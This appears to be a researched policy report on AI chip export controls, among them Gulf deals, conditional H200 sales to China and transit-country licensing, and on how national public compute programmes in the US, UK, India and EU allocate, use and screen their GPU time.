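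The department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but its announcement didn't specify them. A published quota lets a government see what it will get and complain if its neighbour gets more. With a private deal, Kenya or Vietnam can't easily tell what the Emirates offered, beyond large investments in the United States, or what they would have to offer to get a similar deal.

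Negotiated deals make tracking easier in one respect, since the chips go to a few very large sites. Satellites can follow the construction of a 5 GW campus, and inspectors have only a few addresses to visit. None of the main known smuggling cases ran through the Gulf. It is harder to track who uses the chips there over a network. G42 used to have Chinese partners and equipment, which it said it had removed under American pressure. Outsiders cannot check its customer list, and American officials must rely on the companies' own reports.

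### H200s for China, on conditions

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China in return for a 25% surcharge, as first reported in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* (Albergotti, 2025). Other American chipmakers could do the same with similar products.

The rule that followed, published in the Federal Register on 15 January 2026, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well within these limits. AMD's MI325X, which the rule also names, has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the TPP limit to include it. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are well over the limit.

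An exporter has to make a long list of certifications. The most important for allocation put American buyers first:

- The sale must not delay any order from a customer in the United States for any of the exporter's advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times.
- The chips must not use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- Total exports of the model to China and Macau must not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers since the model went on sale.

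If Nvidia had shipped 1.5 million H200s to American customers, it could export up to 750,000. The allowance grows only when American customers buy more H200s, and they are moving to newer models, so it will soon be more or less fixed. This limit is probably the easiest condition to enforce, because Nvidia has the sales records and BIS can ask for them. The condition on factory capacity is much harder to check, since it depends on what TSMC would have made instead.

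The exporter must also certify that the chips aren't for military use, describe how the final recipient screens its customers and guards its building, and list any remote users in China and seven other countries. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no faster than declared. This test catches mislabelled chips but can't show what happens to chips after delivery.

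Trump imposed the 25% payment separately from the rule, in a proclamation of 14 January 2026 that put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States. The rule relaxes the policy only for exports from the United States, and the laboratory tests have to take place there, so a chip made in Taiwan must enter the country and incur the tariff before it can go to China. The US Constitution forbids a direct tax on exports.

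### 880,000 approvals and few deliveries

For months the public had only scattered reports of who had received licences. In mid-May, The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* listed Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com among about ten approved buyers, with each licence covering up to 75,000 chips. In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the department's records. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

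The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). If all 879,868 approved chips were H200s, which have about the same processing speed as H100s, they would add three quarters to the computing power that Chinese companies lawfully owned at the end of 2025. They would also exceed Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled by then.

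Hardly any of the approved chips had arrived. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". Grunewald's estimate of 40,000 H200s in mainland China by November is under 5% of the approvals. An approval figure is therefore very poor evidence of where chips are, and adding it to a national total would greatly overstate that total.

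The Chinese government was the main obstacle. Its objections had prevented any H200 sales to Chinese companies by mid-May, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in July, even though more buyers had US licences. The first shipments went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, after China approved them under its own import licences.

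James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that China also requires most of each company's American allowance to stay outside the mainland. But the American rule opens case-by-case review only to users located in China or Macau, and still presumes denial for Chinese companies' sites elsewhere. If both governments stick to their terms, companies will have no permitted place to use a large part of the allowance.

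### An approved company with an empty office

The buyers' names raised doubts about BIS's vetting because Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. But Inquisitr notes that some buyers were added to the list only after BIS had cleared them. The list also isn't an export ban, and the H200 rule defines military users separately. The approvals show that two departments judge these companies differently, but they don't prove that the chips have gone to the army.

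The case of New Matrix is more troubling. BIS approved the company, founded 17 months earlier, to assemble H200s into servers. According to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), a republished New York Times investigation, reporters who visited its listed address in a Beijing industrial park found a bare shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory didn't include the firm, and the property managers had no record of it.

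Chinese corporate records link New Matrix's owners to a private equity fund that the US put on a trade blacklist in 2024. Two analysts who examined the records thought the company might be a front for firms associated with the fund. 彭 (2026), in *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」*, identifies the fund as Wise Road and says no government has confirmed the analysts' suspicion. The newspaper had raised similar questions in September about another approved company, Maginfra.

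An empty office doesn't show where any chips went, and a real company can have an out-of-date address. But New Matrix's role exposes a weakness in the H200 rule. The certifications about customer screening and building security concern the final recipient, even though an assembler handles every chip first. The rule does bar blacklisted parties from a transaction. It is much less clear whether that covers a new company whose owners have ties to a blacklisted fund, and the question would come up only if somebody looked into the ownership.

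BIS may also have rushed its approvals. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 exports faster. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026), which is based on the same report, says some approvals went through over other agencies' objections. The sources are unnamed, but the New Matrix approval is what one would expect if they are right.

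The payment gives the government another reason to approve sales. At $25,000 a chip, 880,000 H200s would cost $22 billion, and the government's quarter would be $5.5 billion, more than ten times the administration's fiscal 2027 budget request for BIS. The 40,000 chips that have probably arrived would have brought in about $250 million.

### Do the sales keep China dependent?

Supporters of the sales think China will get AI chips from somebody, so Nvidia may as well sell them. Chinese developers who write their software for Nvidia's chips have less reason to adapt it to Huawei's. Nvidia can spend the revenue on designing better chips, while Huawei loses customers whose orders would help it improve. According to Tom's Hardware, American officials seem to have concluded that selling the H200 while withholding newer generations could slow China's effort to develop its own chips without giving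 up the American lead. Brookings similarly argues that policymakers shouldn't jeopardise American companies' advantage in world markets by trying to contain China.

Opponents reply that the H200 is much better than the H20, the model previously allowed. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, says in *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth* that the H200 is more than six times as powerful and could help Chinese developers of large models stay competitive. Computing power is scarce in China, and Huawei makes far less of it than Nvidia. A Chinese company that gets 75,000 H200s can train better models and serve more customers, and the state can require it to share the results with the army. The purchasing notices that name Nvidia's products suggest that the army would be interested.

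The argument about dependence is weaker because Beijing restricts what companies can buy. MERICS reports that it has let a few important model developers import limited numbers of Nvidia chips while pushing everyone else towards Chinese ones. The laboratories that most need Nvidia chips get some and Huawei keeps the rest of the market, so China gets much of the benefit with little harm to Huawei. James thinks the sales have come too late for Nvidia, because Chinese chips already dominate. Beijing decides how much China buys within the limit Washington sets, and it has chosen an amount that doesn't leave the country dependent.

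The argument that chip sales to China fund research is weak so far, because 40,000 chips would bring in about $1 billion, or 1% of Nvidia's compute revenue in fiscal 2025. Full use of the approvals would pay for a lot of research, but it would also strengthen the opponents' case by nearly doubling China's legal stock of chips.

American policy on renting out chips is also hard to reconcile with its policy on selling them. In November BIS justified its limits on remote access by warning that rented computing power could help develop weapons of mass destruction and support cyber-espionage. A foreign data centre needs a licence once it provides a Chinese company with the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Yet Alibaba had a licence to receive 75,000 H200s, about a hundred times as many chips. The two rules don't strictly conflict, because BIS reviews both kinds of application case by case, but an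 official who took the warning seriously would presumably have been reluctant to approve the delivery.

### Five countries and an American exemption

The latest American rule restricts exports to possible transit countries instead of China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of what the bureau calls a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Companies don't need the licence if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the shipments.

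The new rule is more generous to American cloud companies than the Diffusion Rule was. Microsoft could have put up to 7% of its AI computing power in Malaysia under the old rule, but now faces no limit there. A Malaysian company that wants to build a data centre in the country still has to apply for a licence and wait for a decision.

The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) warned that the exemption could give American cloud firms an advantage in Thailand while other operators faced tighter controls and higher costs. Thailand Business News' *Washington’s New AI Chip Mandate Tests Thailand’s Tech Ambitions* (2026) described it as a test of the country's plans to become a technology centre. A Thai bank can still rent computing power from an American company's data centre in Thailand, but the profits and control go abroad, and the US government could later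 tell that company whom to serve.

Malaysia has particular reason to feel unfairly treated. In July 2025 it began requiring its own permit, with 30 days' notice, for exporting or transshipping American AI chips, which is roughly what the US had asked of it, yet sixteen months later it was on the list. The new rule also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, stricter chip licensing and a lower status in the American export system. The US can easily defend the list, since so many of the known smuggling routes run through Southeast Asia.

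The exemption depends on BIS being able to tell which companies are American, and an address isn't enough to show that. RiCloud AI is based in San Jose, but its parent is in Shenzhen. A separate requirement covers companies with Chinese parents wherever they are, so RiCloud should still need a licence, though the exporter would have to check its ownership to know that. Aivres, also in California, would be a harder case if it wanted to run data centres in Malaysia, because its blacklisted Chinese shareholder reportedly owned a third of it, which may be too little to count as its parent.

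Checking another of the rule's exemptions would take even better information. The rule's limits on remote access don't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks videos for a social media feed. Those systems can run on the same chips that train large models. If a data centre falsely declared that ByteDance's 5,000 Blackwells were being used to recommend videos, satellite images, customs records and location checks wouldn't reveal it. BIS would need records from inside the data centre.

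Independent data-centre companies bear most of this burden. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the rule as a large increase in scrutiny for third-party operators. Those that were already providing Chinese companies with more than the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or face future restrictions. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to several data centres together if their networks let them operate as one, so operators can't avoid it by spreading work among them. The law firm also notes that a licence may become necessary when a site takes on new customers, long after the chips arrived. To enforce that part of the rule, BIS has to keep monitoring who uses the chips, because a record of the original sale won't help much.

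### American buyers first, and a vote for Congress

The GAIN AI Act, proposed by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would make chipmakers offer advanced chips to buyers in the United States before selling them to China or other countries under arms embargoes. An exporter would have to certify that American buyers had had the first chance to buy, that it had no backlog of American orders and that it wasn't giving the foreign buyer a better price. The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final law that December.

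Amazon and Microsoft supported the bill. Nvidia opposed it and said the company never deprived American customers to serve others. The January 2026 rule applied much of the same idea to the H200, with BIS judging the exporter's evidence.

Putting American buyers first requires tracking order books instead of chips, and order books are easy to manipulate. A large American customer could order more than it needs to maintain a backlog, and Nvidia could quote long delivery times so that no order counts as late. The priority would also favour companies that are already ahead. The five American companies that own most of the world's AI computing power also place the largest orders, so a small American laboratory would be ahead of Tencent in the queue but still behind Meta.

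The buyer's location also does not determine who benefits. ByteDance can lawfully rent Blackwells in American data centres, and the cloud company that buys those chips is an American buyer. The bill could therefore give priority to a company that then rents the chips to the kind of user the bill was meant to put last.

Mast's AI Overwatch Act would treat sales of advanced chips to China and other countries of concern somewhat like arms sales. As introduced, the bill would give Congress 30 days' notice of a proposed licence and the power to block the sale with a joint resolution. It would also make it easier for trusted American companies to send chips to their own data centres in friendly countries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in January 2026, and by early December it was reportedly in the negotiated text of the new defence bill, which hadn't yet passed.

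Congress's veto would probably be weaker than it sounds, because a president can veto a joint resolution and overriding that takes two thirds of both chambers. Congress has had a similar power over arms sales for decades and has never used it to stop one. The 30 days' notice may be more useful. Mast had to release the H200 records months after BIS approved the licences, and reporters looked for New Matrix's office after its approval. With the notice, a committee's staff could have sent somebody to the address before the licence was approved.

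That would work only if the notices were few enough to read and named assemblers and other intermediaries as well as the final buyers. BIS expected the H200 rule to add about 100 licence applications a year, or two a week, which a small staff could manage. The same staff couldn't track 75,000 chips after delivery, so Congress would depend on the same customer lists and company reports as BIS.

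## Public computing programmes: giving compute to beneficial uses

Most university researchers couldn't afford many AI chips even without export controls. Several governments therefore buy or rent chips and give selected users time on them, free or below cost. Sastry and colleagues argue that access to compute may matter as much to a society as access to the internet.

### Who goes without

The usual evidence that academics need more compute is a small survey. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) asked academics over three weeks in April 2024 what compute they could use for their experiments, and 50 replied. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing, as *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports. Even with four H100s, a training run of 10²³ operations, a hundredth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, would take about two years.

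The survey reached people by word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so 85% is a rough figure, but other accounts give a similar picture. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a workshop for the National Science Foundation (NSF), describes American laboratories whose members share anything from old gaming cards to a few A100s. Shared university clusters typically have a few hundred data-centre GPUs.

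National computing resources haven't removed these differences. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, the American universities with the most research activity supplied about 71% of the users of those resources between 2014 and 2023 and used roughly three quarters of the computing time. This may be fair, because those universities also employ many of the people who need large computers.

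It's less clear how much research suffers from a lack of compute. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 6,517 papers, surveyed 229 first authors, and found that papers that used more compute tended to get more citations. But strong research groups attract both money and citations, so the correlation doesn't show that more chips would help a weaker group. A later study of papers from leading language-technology conferences, *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), reached the conclusion stated in its title.

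The differences between countries are larger. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2024) lists where the largest cloud companies rent out AI chips and sorts countries into a "Compute North" with chips suited to training, a "Compute South" with chips better suited to running finished models, and a "Compute Desert" with none. A later count by the same three researchers found such chips in just over 30 countries. Their method leaves out chips that universities, governments and smaller cloud companies own, so a country in the Compute Desert may still have some.

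A country can host a data centre without controlling it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, found that American companies operated nearly half of them, weighted by investment. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists Malaysia and Indonesia among the places where American cloud companies have opened or announced sites. A Malaysian university can rent chips at such a site, but the company sets the price.

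### How much the programmes have

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024 and has no fixed size, because it passes on computing time and credits from federal agencies and over 25 private partners. The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) has its own machines, the largest of which is Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips according to the UK government. A GH200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100. AIRR also has 32 of the 72 servers in Zenith, a Cambridge machine that entered service in August 2026, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith quickstart*. Each server has eight AMD MI355X chips, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

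In India, by contrast, private companies install the chips and the government subsidises the people who use them, under the IndiaAI Mission. IANS (2026) reports that the programme had 38,231 GPUs in March 2026. Their speeds vary widely, but the first round of bidding alone included 12,896 H100s and 1,480 H200s, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

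The European Union had chosen 19 sites as "AI factories", which combine a public supercomputer with help for companies and researchers, by October 2025. The largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200s and is used for both AI and other science. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, opened a cluster of 256 A100s to outside researchers in 2023. This is the smallest scheme here and the only one solely for AI safety research.

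| Programme | Size in H100e | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|
| US NAIRR | no fixed size | American researchers and educators |
| UK AIRR | about 6,100 | UK researchers, companies and public bodies |
| IndiaAI Mission | at least 14,400 | Indian start-ups, small firms, researchers and government bodies |
| EU AI factories (JUPITER only) | about 24,000 | European researchers and companies |
| Center for AI Safety | about 80 | AI safety researchers |

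The four programmes with a known figure have a combined computing power of about 1% of the 5 million H100e that Google owned at the end of 2025. Google had about 800 times as much computing power as AIRR. In the third quarter of 2026, shipments of Google's TPUs added the equivalent of AIRR's total computing power about every seven hours.

NAIRR is becoming permanent. It was due to expire in January 2026 (GovExec, 2026), but in September the NSF announced an operations centre for it. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run the operations centre with $35 million over five years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). The money is for coordination, a website and user support. Even if the centre spent it all on H100s at $1.80 an hour, it could rent only about 440 for the five years, so NAIRR's future size depends on what its partners continue to lend. Senators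 reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish NAIRR in law (MeriTalk).

### Peer review, a lottery and ministers' choices

The UK has the most elaborate selection process. In 2026 the government's *AI open access call* offered up to 8 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI (a GPU hour is one chip for one hour), about a sixth of what the machine could supply in a year. Projects could ask for between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours, and if each received the maximum, there would be enough for only five.

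Applicants had to review up to five proposals each, all from a different pool, so that marking a rival down couldn't help the reviewer's own bid. Those who missed the review deadline were disqualified. Proposals were sorted into three tiers by score. The top tier got compute first, with a partial lottery if there wasn't enough for everyone, and a further lottery could distribute what was left among the middle tier. Officials from the science ministry and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, made the final decision.

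A lottery is a reasonable way to allocate time on a £225 million machine among proposals that are almost equally good, because reviewers can't reliably rank them. If chance alone separates some winners from some losers, researchers could also compare what the two groups publish over the next few years to estimate what the computing time achieved.

Peer review works only within limits that ministers set. Proposals had to fit one of six priority areas, such as fusion energy, medical research or engineering biology. Officials may also pause a project when they need the machine for "urgent national requirements". An earlier call, the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), gave priority to fields including defence and national security, and an independent panel judged the proposals.

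Other hours are allocated outside open competition. Start-ups that the government's £500 million Sovereign AI fund invests in can get up to 1 million hours each, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. That maximum is an eighth of the open call's budget. A further 6 million hours over three years go to one group of research fellows, or 500,000 each, according to UKRI's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource*.

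The open call's reviewers also considered applicants' previous use of GPUs, which favours people who already have access to them. Beginners can use the Gateway route, which offers up to 10,000 GPU hours over three months, according to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. That is about the same as running four or five chips continuously, roughly twice what a typical academic in the 2024 survey had, and the chips are much better than those many of them use.

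NAIRR is free to use and also has a starter allocation for testing code before a full proposal, according to UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*. Europe's AI factories similarly have a quick route for small requests and expert review for large ones.

India relies more on price and formal qualifications. Subsidised chips cost around 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. Start-ups need official recognition and experience in AI, while researchers need an h-index of at least 5 (five papers with at least five citations each) or equivalent citations, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026). The portal automatically approves requests for under 5,000 GPU hours (26 days on an eight-chip server) once a month, and a committee reviews anything larger.

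India held a separate and much more competitive selection to choose who would build its own large models. The government received more than 500 proposals and selected 12 start-ups in the first two phases, according to India's Press Information Bureau. Sarvam, a Bangalore company, received the largest single allocation, 4,096 H100s, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. The article's figures show a subsidy of 40% of the project's cost, despite the headline.

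### Too many applicants in Bristol, idle chips in India

Isambard-AI supported around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, and every call for access was oversubscribed, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. The university runs the machine and has an interest in its success, but the use of lotteries to allocate time also suggests that demand exceeds supply. Free computing time will attract some people who wouldn't pay for it, so oversubscription alone is weak evidence that the UK should buy more.

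In India, by contrast, only a fifth of the programme's GPUs were in use in March 2026. Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) attributed this to slow installation, slow allocation and users' lack of money. The website veda.ng gives the underlying figures as 33,099 GPUs committed, 12,638 assigned and 7,418 used, but had not seen the full letter they came from. A month earlier, the Takshashila Institution had put the number in use at 15,114. The higher figure may include chips that were reserved but not in use. By either count, most of the chips were not being used for subsidised work.

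Parliamentary figures suggest even lower use. By August the government had approved 237 projects for 9.3 million GPU hours, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). All 38,231 GPUs could deliver that in about ten days. The total may leave out the companies building large models, because Sarvam's allocation alone could use that many hours in three months.

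Users complain about the terms as well as the paperwork. Singh (2026), in *India's AI compute race*, quotes a cloud consultant, Abhijeet Kate, who says a seven-day limit on leases makes it risky to adapt a model because the job may not finish in time. He also says over 60% of the start-ups that request access want to run models rather than train them. A company with a chatbot needs a few chips every day for years, so a research-style grant suits it poorly.

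The government has responded by protecting the companies that bought the chips. In October 2026 an official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake" in India and that these companies should be able to sell computing time to anyone in the world at commercial rates. In the newest bidding round, for another 10,000 GPUs, the government plans to buy five years of chip time in advance. At the earlier average bid of 115 rupees an hour, five years on all of them would cost 50 billion rupees, almost half of the Mission's whole budget. Taxpayers would then pay for any idle chips, some of which would be very outdated by the fifth year.

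### What have they produced?

Researchers have used Isambard-AI to study dementia, to build language models for Welsh and Scottish Gaelic, and to detect illness in dairy cows from video. In India, Sarvam has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and other government-supported groups have launched speech, video and multilingual models. The NSF says NAIRR has supported over 800 research projects.

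None of these lists shows what would have happened without the programme. A good dementia research group might have found chips elsewhere, or done nearly as well with a smaller model. Counts of projects and users mostly measure how widely a programme spread its computing hours. The UK could estimate its programme's effect much better, at little cost, by following up the winners and losers of its lotteries and comparing their results.

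### Who decides what is beneficial?

The UK gives compute to public science in six priority areas that ministers think promising. The case for this is that companies do too little of such work, because a better fusion model or a cheaper diagnosis benefits people who will never pay the researcher. But Britain already does well in these areas, so the policy may mainly help researchers who need it least. A historian or an economist with a good idea doesn't qualify unless the idea fits one of the areas.

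Some would put safety and defensive work first, for much the same reason. A method for detecting a dangerous model protects everyone, but its inventor captures little of the value. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs the research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that safety researchers and those working on India's many languages should get a basic allocation with little paperwork. NAIRR's official goals include better interpretability, security and trust in AI, and some Isambard-AI projects work on the safety of advanced models.

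Very little compute is dedicated to safety research. The Center for AI Safety's cluster could deliver the equivalent of about 700,000 H100 hours in a year, half of the largest single award in the UK's open call. More chips also wouldn't give safety researchers full access to companies' models. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* notes that companies often let academics send questions to a model but not examine the model itself, which limits their research. Open-weight models help, but some of the most important questions concern models that companies keep private.

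Others care most about which countries get access. India's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser (2025) wants compute, data and models treated as shared resources because a handful of global companies and cities now control them. But most countries in the "Compute Desert" can't afford a programme like India's, which is worth over $1 billion. The American and British programmes require users to be in the country or have a partner there, so a laboratory in Malawi can't use them on its own. Selling India's spare capacity abroad might help a little, but buyers would pay commercial rates.

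A final position is that officials shouldn't choose at all. The Takshashila Institution proposes vouchers that users could spend with any cloud company that meets common technical standards, on condition that they publish the resulting models and data. Vouchers would end the queues and let users pick the chips they need, but they would also make the programme's chips harder to track, because the work would be spread over many providers. Requiring users to publish everything is also a bad rule for the few biological or hacking models that could do serious harm.

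Allocating public compute by price alone would give it to the people who can pay, who already have chips. Subbarao thinks allocating it first come, first served favours institutions with staff who know how to write proposals.

People who agree on the purpose still disagree about how many projects should share the chips. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India told Singh that India should concentrate them on "a few deserving players". That makes sense if the aim is to train a large model. Sarvam's 4,096 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about ten weeks. Dividing the same chips equally among the 237 approved projects would give each one 17. But 17 H100s are plenty for most scientific models, and concentrating the chips on one developer relies on officials to choose the right one.

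### Small, soon outdated and close to industry

Under the assumptions used earlier for training times, all of Isambard-AI would take about 17 months to do 10²⁶ operations. The largest award in the open call allows about 2 × 10²⁴, a fiftieth of that. Public programmes can't give academics enough compute to train frontier models, and none of those described here comes close. But the award would cover about 20 training runs of 10²³ operations, each larger than AlphaFold 2's, so the programmes can still support useful science even though they are too small to justify claims of national independence in AI.

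Public machines also age quickly. In November 2025 AIRR's second machine was Dawn, which has 1,024 Intel chips. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* now lists only Isambard-AI and Zenith. The government has promised to expand the country's public compute twenty-fold in five years, according to its *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025). That is 1.8-fold a year, while the computing power that chip designers sell has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If both rates held, Britain's public share of the world's compute would fall by about four fifths over the five years, even with the promise kept.

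Industry is involved in every national scheme. Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Dell and HPE are AIRR's official partners, and NAIRR's include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. Free credits let researchers use models their universities couldn't build, but students also learn to use the donors' products, and a partner can contribute less the next year. Owning the machine, as the UK does, protects against such cuts, though the government still has to buy chips from one of the same few companies.

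The dispute over Sarvam raised another risk, that a company could use public chips to build a private business. In November 2026, critics objected that Sarvam was hosting Chinese open-weight models on its commercial platform. Webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026) reports that S. Krishnan, the top official in the technology ministry, said the government had found no misuse of its support. Sarvam says the platform runs on GPUs it bought with private money, according to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026).

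That answer is good if it's true, and records of which jobs ran on which chips could settle whether it is. The public has only the word of the company and the ministry that chose it. *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, by Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, argues that a company with public support must answer for the technology it was meant to develop. It blames the government more, for backing champions without building an industry around them.

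### Screening the users

Anyone who can train a useful model on shared chips can also train a harmful one. A Gateway award provides about 1.4 × 10²² operations. An award of 70,000 hours, near the bottom of the open call's range, would be enough for 10²³. Engineering biology is both a UK priority area and a field where people worry about misuse, so officials can't screen for danger just by excluding subjects.

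The UK checks who applicants are and what they propose. UKRI carries out due diligence on British and foreign partners under its "trusted research" policy, and in one call it gave projects a trial month before releasing the rest of their computing hours. Reviewers in the 2026 call also had to score how applicants would handle ethical risks, but these reviewers were other applicants, and an expert in fusion or proteins may know very little about weapons. India's published rules test whether an applicant is a real company or researcher, which would stop a crude fraud but not a qualified person with bad intentions.

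After approval, the main record is of how much computing each project uses. Zenith charges projects for the chips they use, including those they leave idle, so the account would show that a team used 40,000 hours in March but not what it computed. Still, a misuser would have little reason to apply, because they would have to describe a project to strangers, name their colleagues and log in under their own identity, when they could rent similar chips commercially with far fewer questions. Stolen accounts are probably a bigger danger than dishonest proposals, which is a good reason for Zenith to require a second proof of identity at login.

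### Has tracking ever guided an allocation?

Programmes use data on their own chips. The UK's application portal shows the people who award computing time how much each project has used, according to Alam (2026). UKRI can move unused hours between its research fellows. Before AIRR opened, UKRI asked researchers what they wanted to run, partly to measure demand (*AIRR Expression of Interest to use UK large scale compute*). In India, evidence that chips were idle helped persuade officials to let providers sell abroad.

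Export rules have made limited use of information about who holds chips elsewhere, since the number of H200s Nvidia may send to China depends on its American sales. Using customs data, satellite images or a chip register to decide which researchers should get public compute has been proposed, but no government is known to have done so.

A register could in principle replace the survey of 50 academics with a list of the chips every university owns, and show a funder which universities have almost none. The registers researchers have designed for export controls would do this badly. For example, CNAS's version would leave out purchases of eight chips or fewer, and the typical academic in the survey had four.
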